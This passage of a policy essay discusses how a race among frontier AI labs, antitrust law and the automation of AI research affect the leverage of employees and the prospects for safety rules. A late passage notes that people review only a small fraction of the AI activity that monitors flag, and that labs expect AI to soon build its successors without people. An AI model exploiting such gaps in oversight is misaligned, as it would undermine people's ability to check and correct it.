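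One lab's restraint is much less reliable. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals' chances of winning improve. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but each further month of lead also adds more to their chances than before, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that with N labs, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each surviving lab keeps. That threshold is 3 times the value for three labs and 8 times for four. Gan's calibration sets the prize at exactly 3 times, so a small act of restraint by one of three labs has no effect on the others. If a spinoff became the fourth lab, the same restraint would make the others go faster.

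A rule may miss the new labs it most needs to cover. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A spinoff can raise billions and train a powerful model before it sells anything, and until then it has only lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about its models and reporting serious incidents. A threshold based only on computing power would cover it sooner. An American rule would also leave out Chinese labs, and some founders might move abroad to escape it, although they would need enough chips there.

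Many lab employees seem to accept that their own employer cannot solve this problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If so, no single lab could have given them what they wanted. They made no threat, unlike the staff who signed the 2023 letter, who threatened to leave if their board refused a demand it had the power to grant.

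The companies' support for binding rules is less certain. Axios quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

### Antitrust limits

Labs might try to agree to slow down without waiting for a law, but American antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay new models resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat with great suspicion. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter labs even from cooperation that would turn out to be legal.

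The antitrust risk of cooperation between labs depends on what they agree to do. Testing each other's models or sharing reports of accidents leaves each lab free to release whatever it likes. A pact to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold does more to slow a race, but it also limits competition more. Until 2024 the American authorities had guidelines on how they would judge collaboration between competitors. Anthropic asked that year for guidance specific to AI safety. Felstead suggests that Congress could create a legal safe harbour for safety collaboration, modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

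The president's approval does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they argued that government officials had known and approved. The companies that signed the 2026 accord agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Using those meetings to agree on release dates would be legally riskier, but the companies are generally free to lobby together for a law that slows all of them down.

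Antitrust law also protects researchers' ability to leave, because labs cannot simply agree not to hire each other's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit over such agreements.

### When AI does the research

Staff have had leverage because labs relied on them to do research, but that reliance is changing. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern".

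*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how labs are gradually delegating their research to AI. The labs have handed over most of the hands-on research work, such as writing code, but much less of the decision-making. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and by November it wrote more than 90 per cent of new code. People still set the overall direction and made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model.

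Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab is worth 100 and its researchers threaten to leave together unless it adopts a policy that would cut its value to 60. If people do most of the research, a walkout might reduce the lab's value to 20, so it should accept. If AI agents can do much of the work, the lab might still be worth 70 without the researchers, and it can refuse. The calculation is the same whether the researchers want to hold back a dangerous model or rush one out. Automation could therefore help a lab keep a good safety rule that staff want to break, but it would also make it easier for a reckless leader to override their objections.

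However, leverage may not decline steadily. Pistillo and colleagues note that once AI does most of a process, the remaining human steps determine its speed. If people do a tenth of the original work and agents do the rest almost instantly, the process runs about ten times as fast. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. The people who provide that input are very hard to do without for now, but the lab also gains more from automating their work than it did from automating anyone else's. If competitors automate this work first, the lab will be under pressure to follow.

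Axios reports that even as labs automate research, they place extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct it. This helps explain why labs still pay those people so much. Google's deal to bring back Shazeer cost $2.7 billion, and Meta offered individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Automation may therefore weaken most employees' leverage before it weakens that of the best-known researchers. A lab can satisfy five famous researchers in private much more easily than 745 employees who have signed a public letter. If the five care mainly about speed or money, the lab will have less reason to listen to anyone who cares about safety.

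Automation could weaken the outside checks too. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A whistleblower law is of little use if no employee has seen the problem. Competition for recruits may also do less to improve safety. Amodei says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. They would have less reason to care if automation let them hire fewer people.

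Founders may keep their leverage longer, because automation also means they need to take fewer colleagues with them. Discovery Loop had only 43 employees when it raised $1.2 billion. But a spinoff still needs chips, and its founders cannot take their old lab's agents.

Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect AI to become able, between 2027 and 2028, to develop its own successors without people. If that is right, employees who want an enforceable rule probably have more bargaining power now than they will in two years. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back a chief executive by threatening to leave. Employees making a similar threat today could instead demand that their lab commit by contract to letting in outside evaluators, or that it stop lobbying against mandatory audits. An audit law would still apply after the lab no longer needed the employees who had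 pressed for it.
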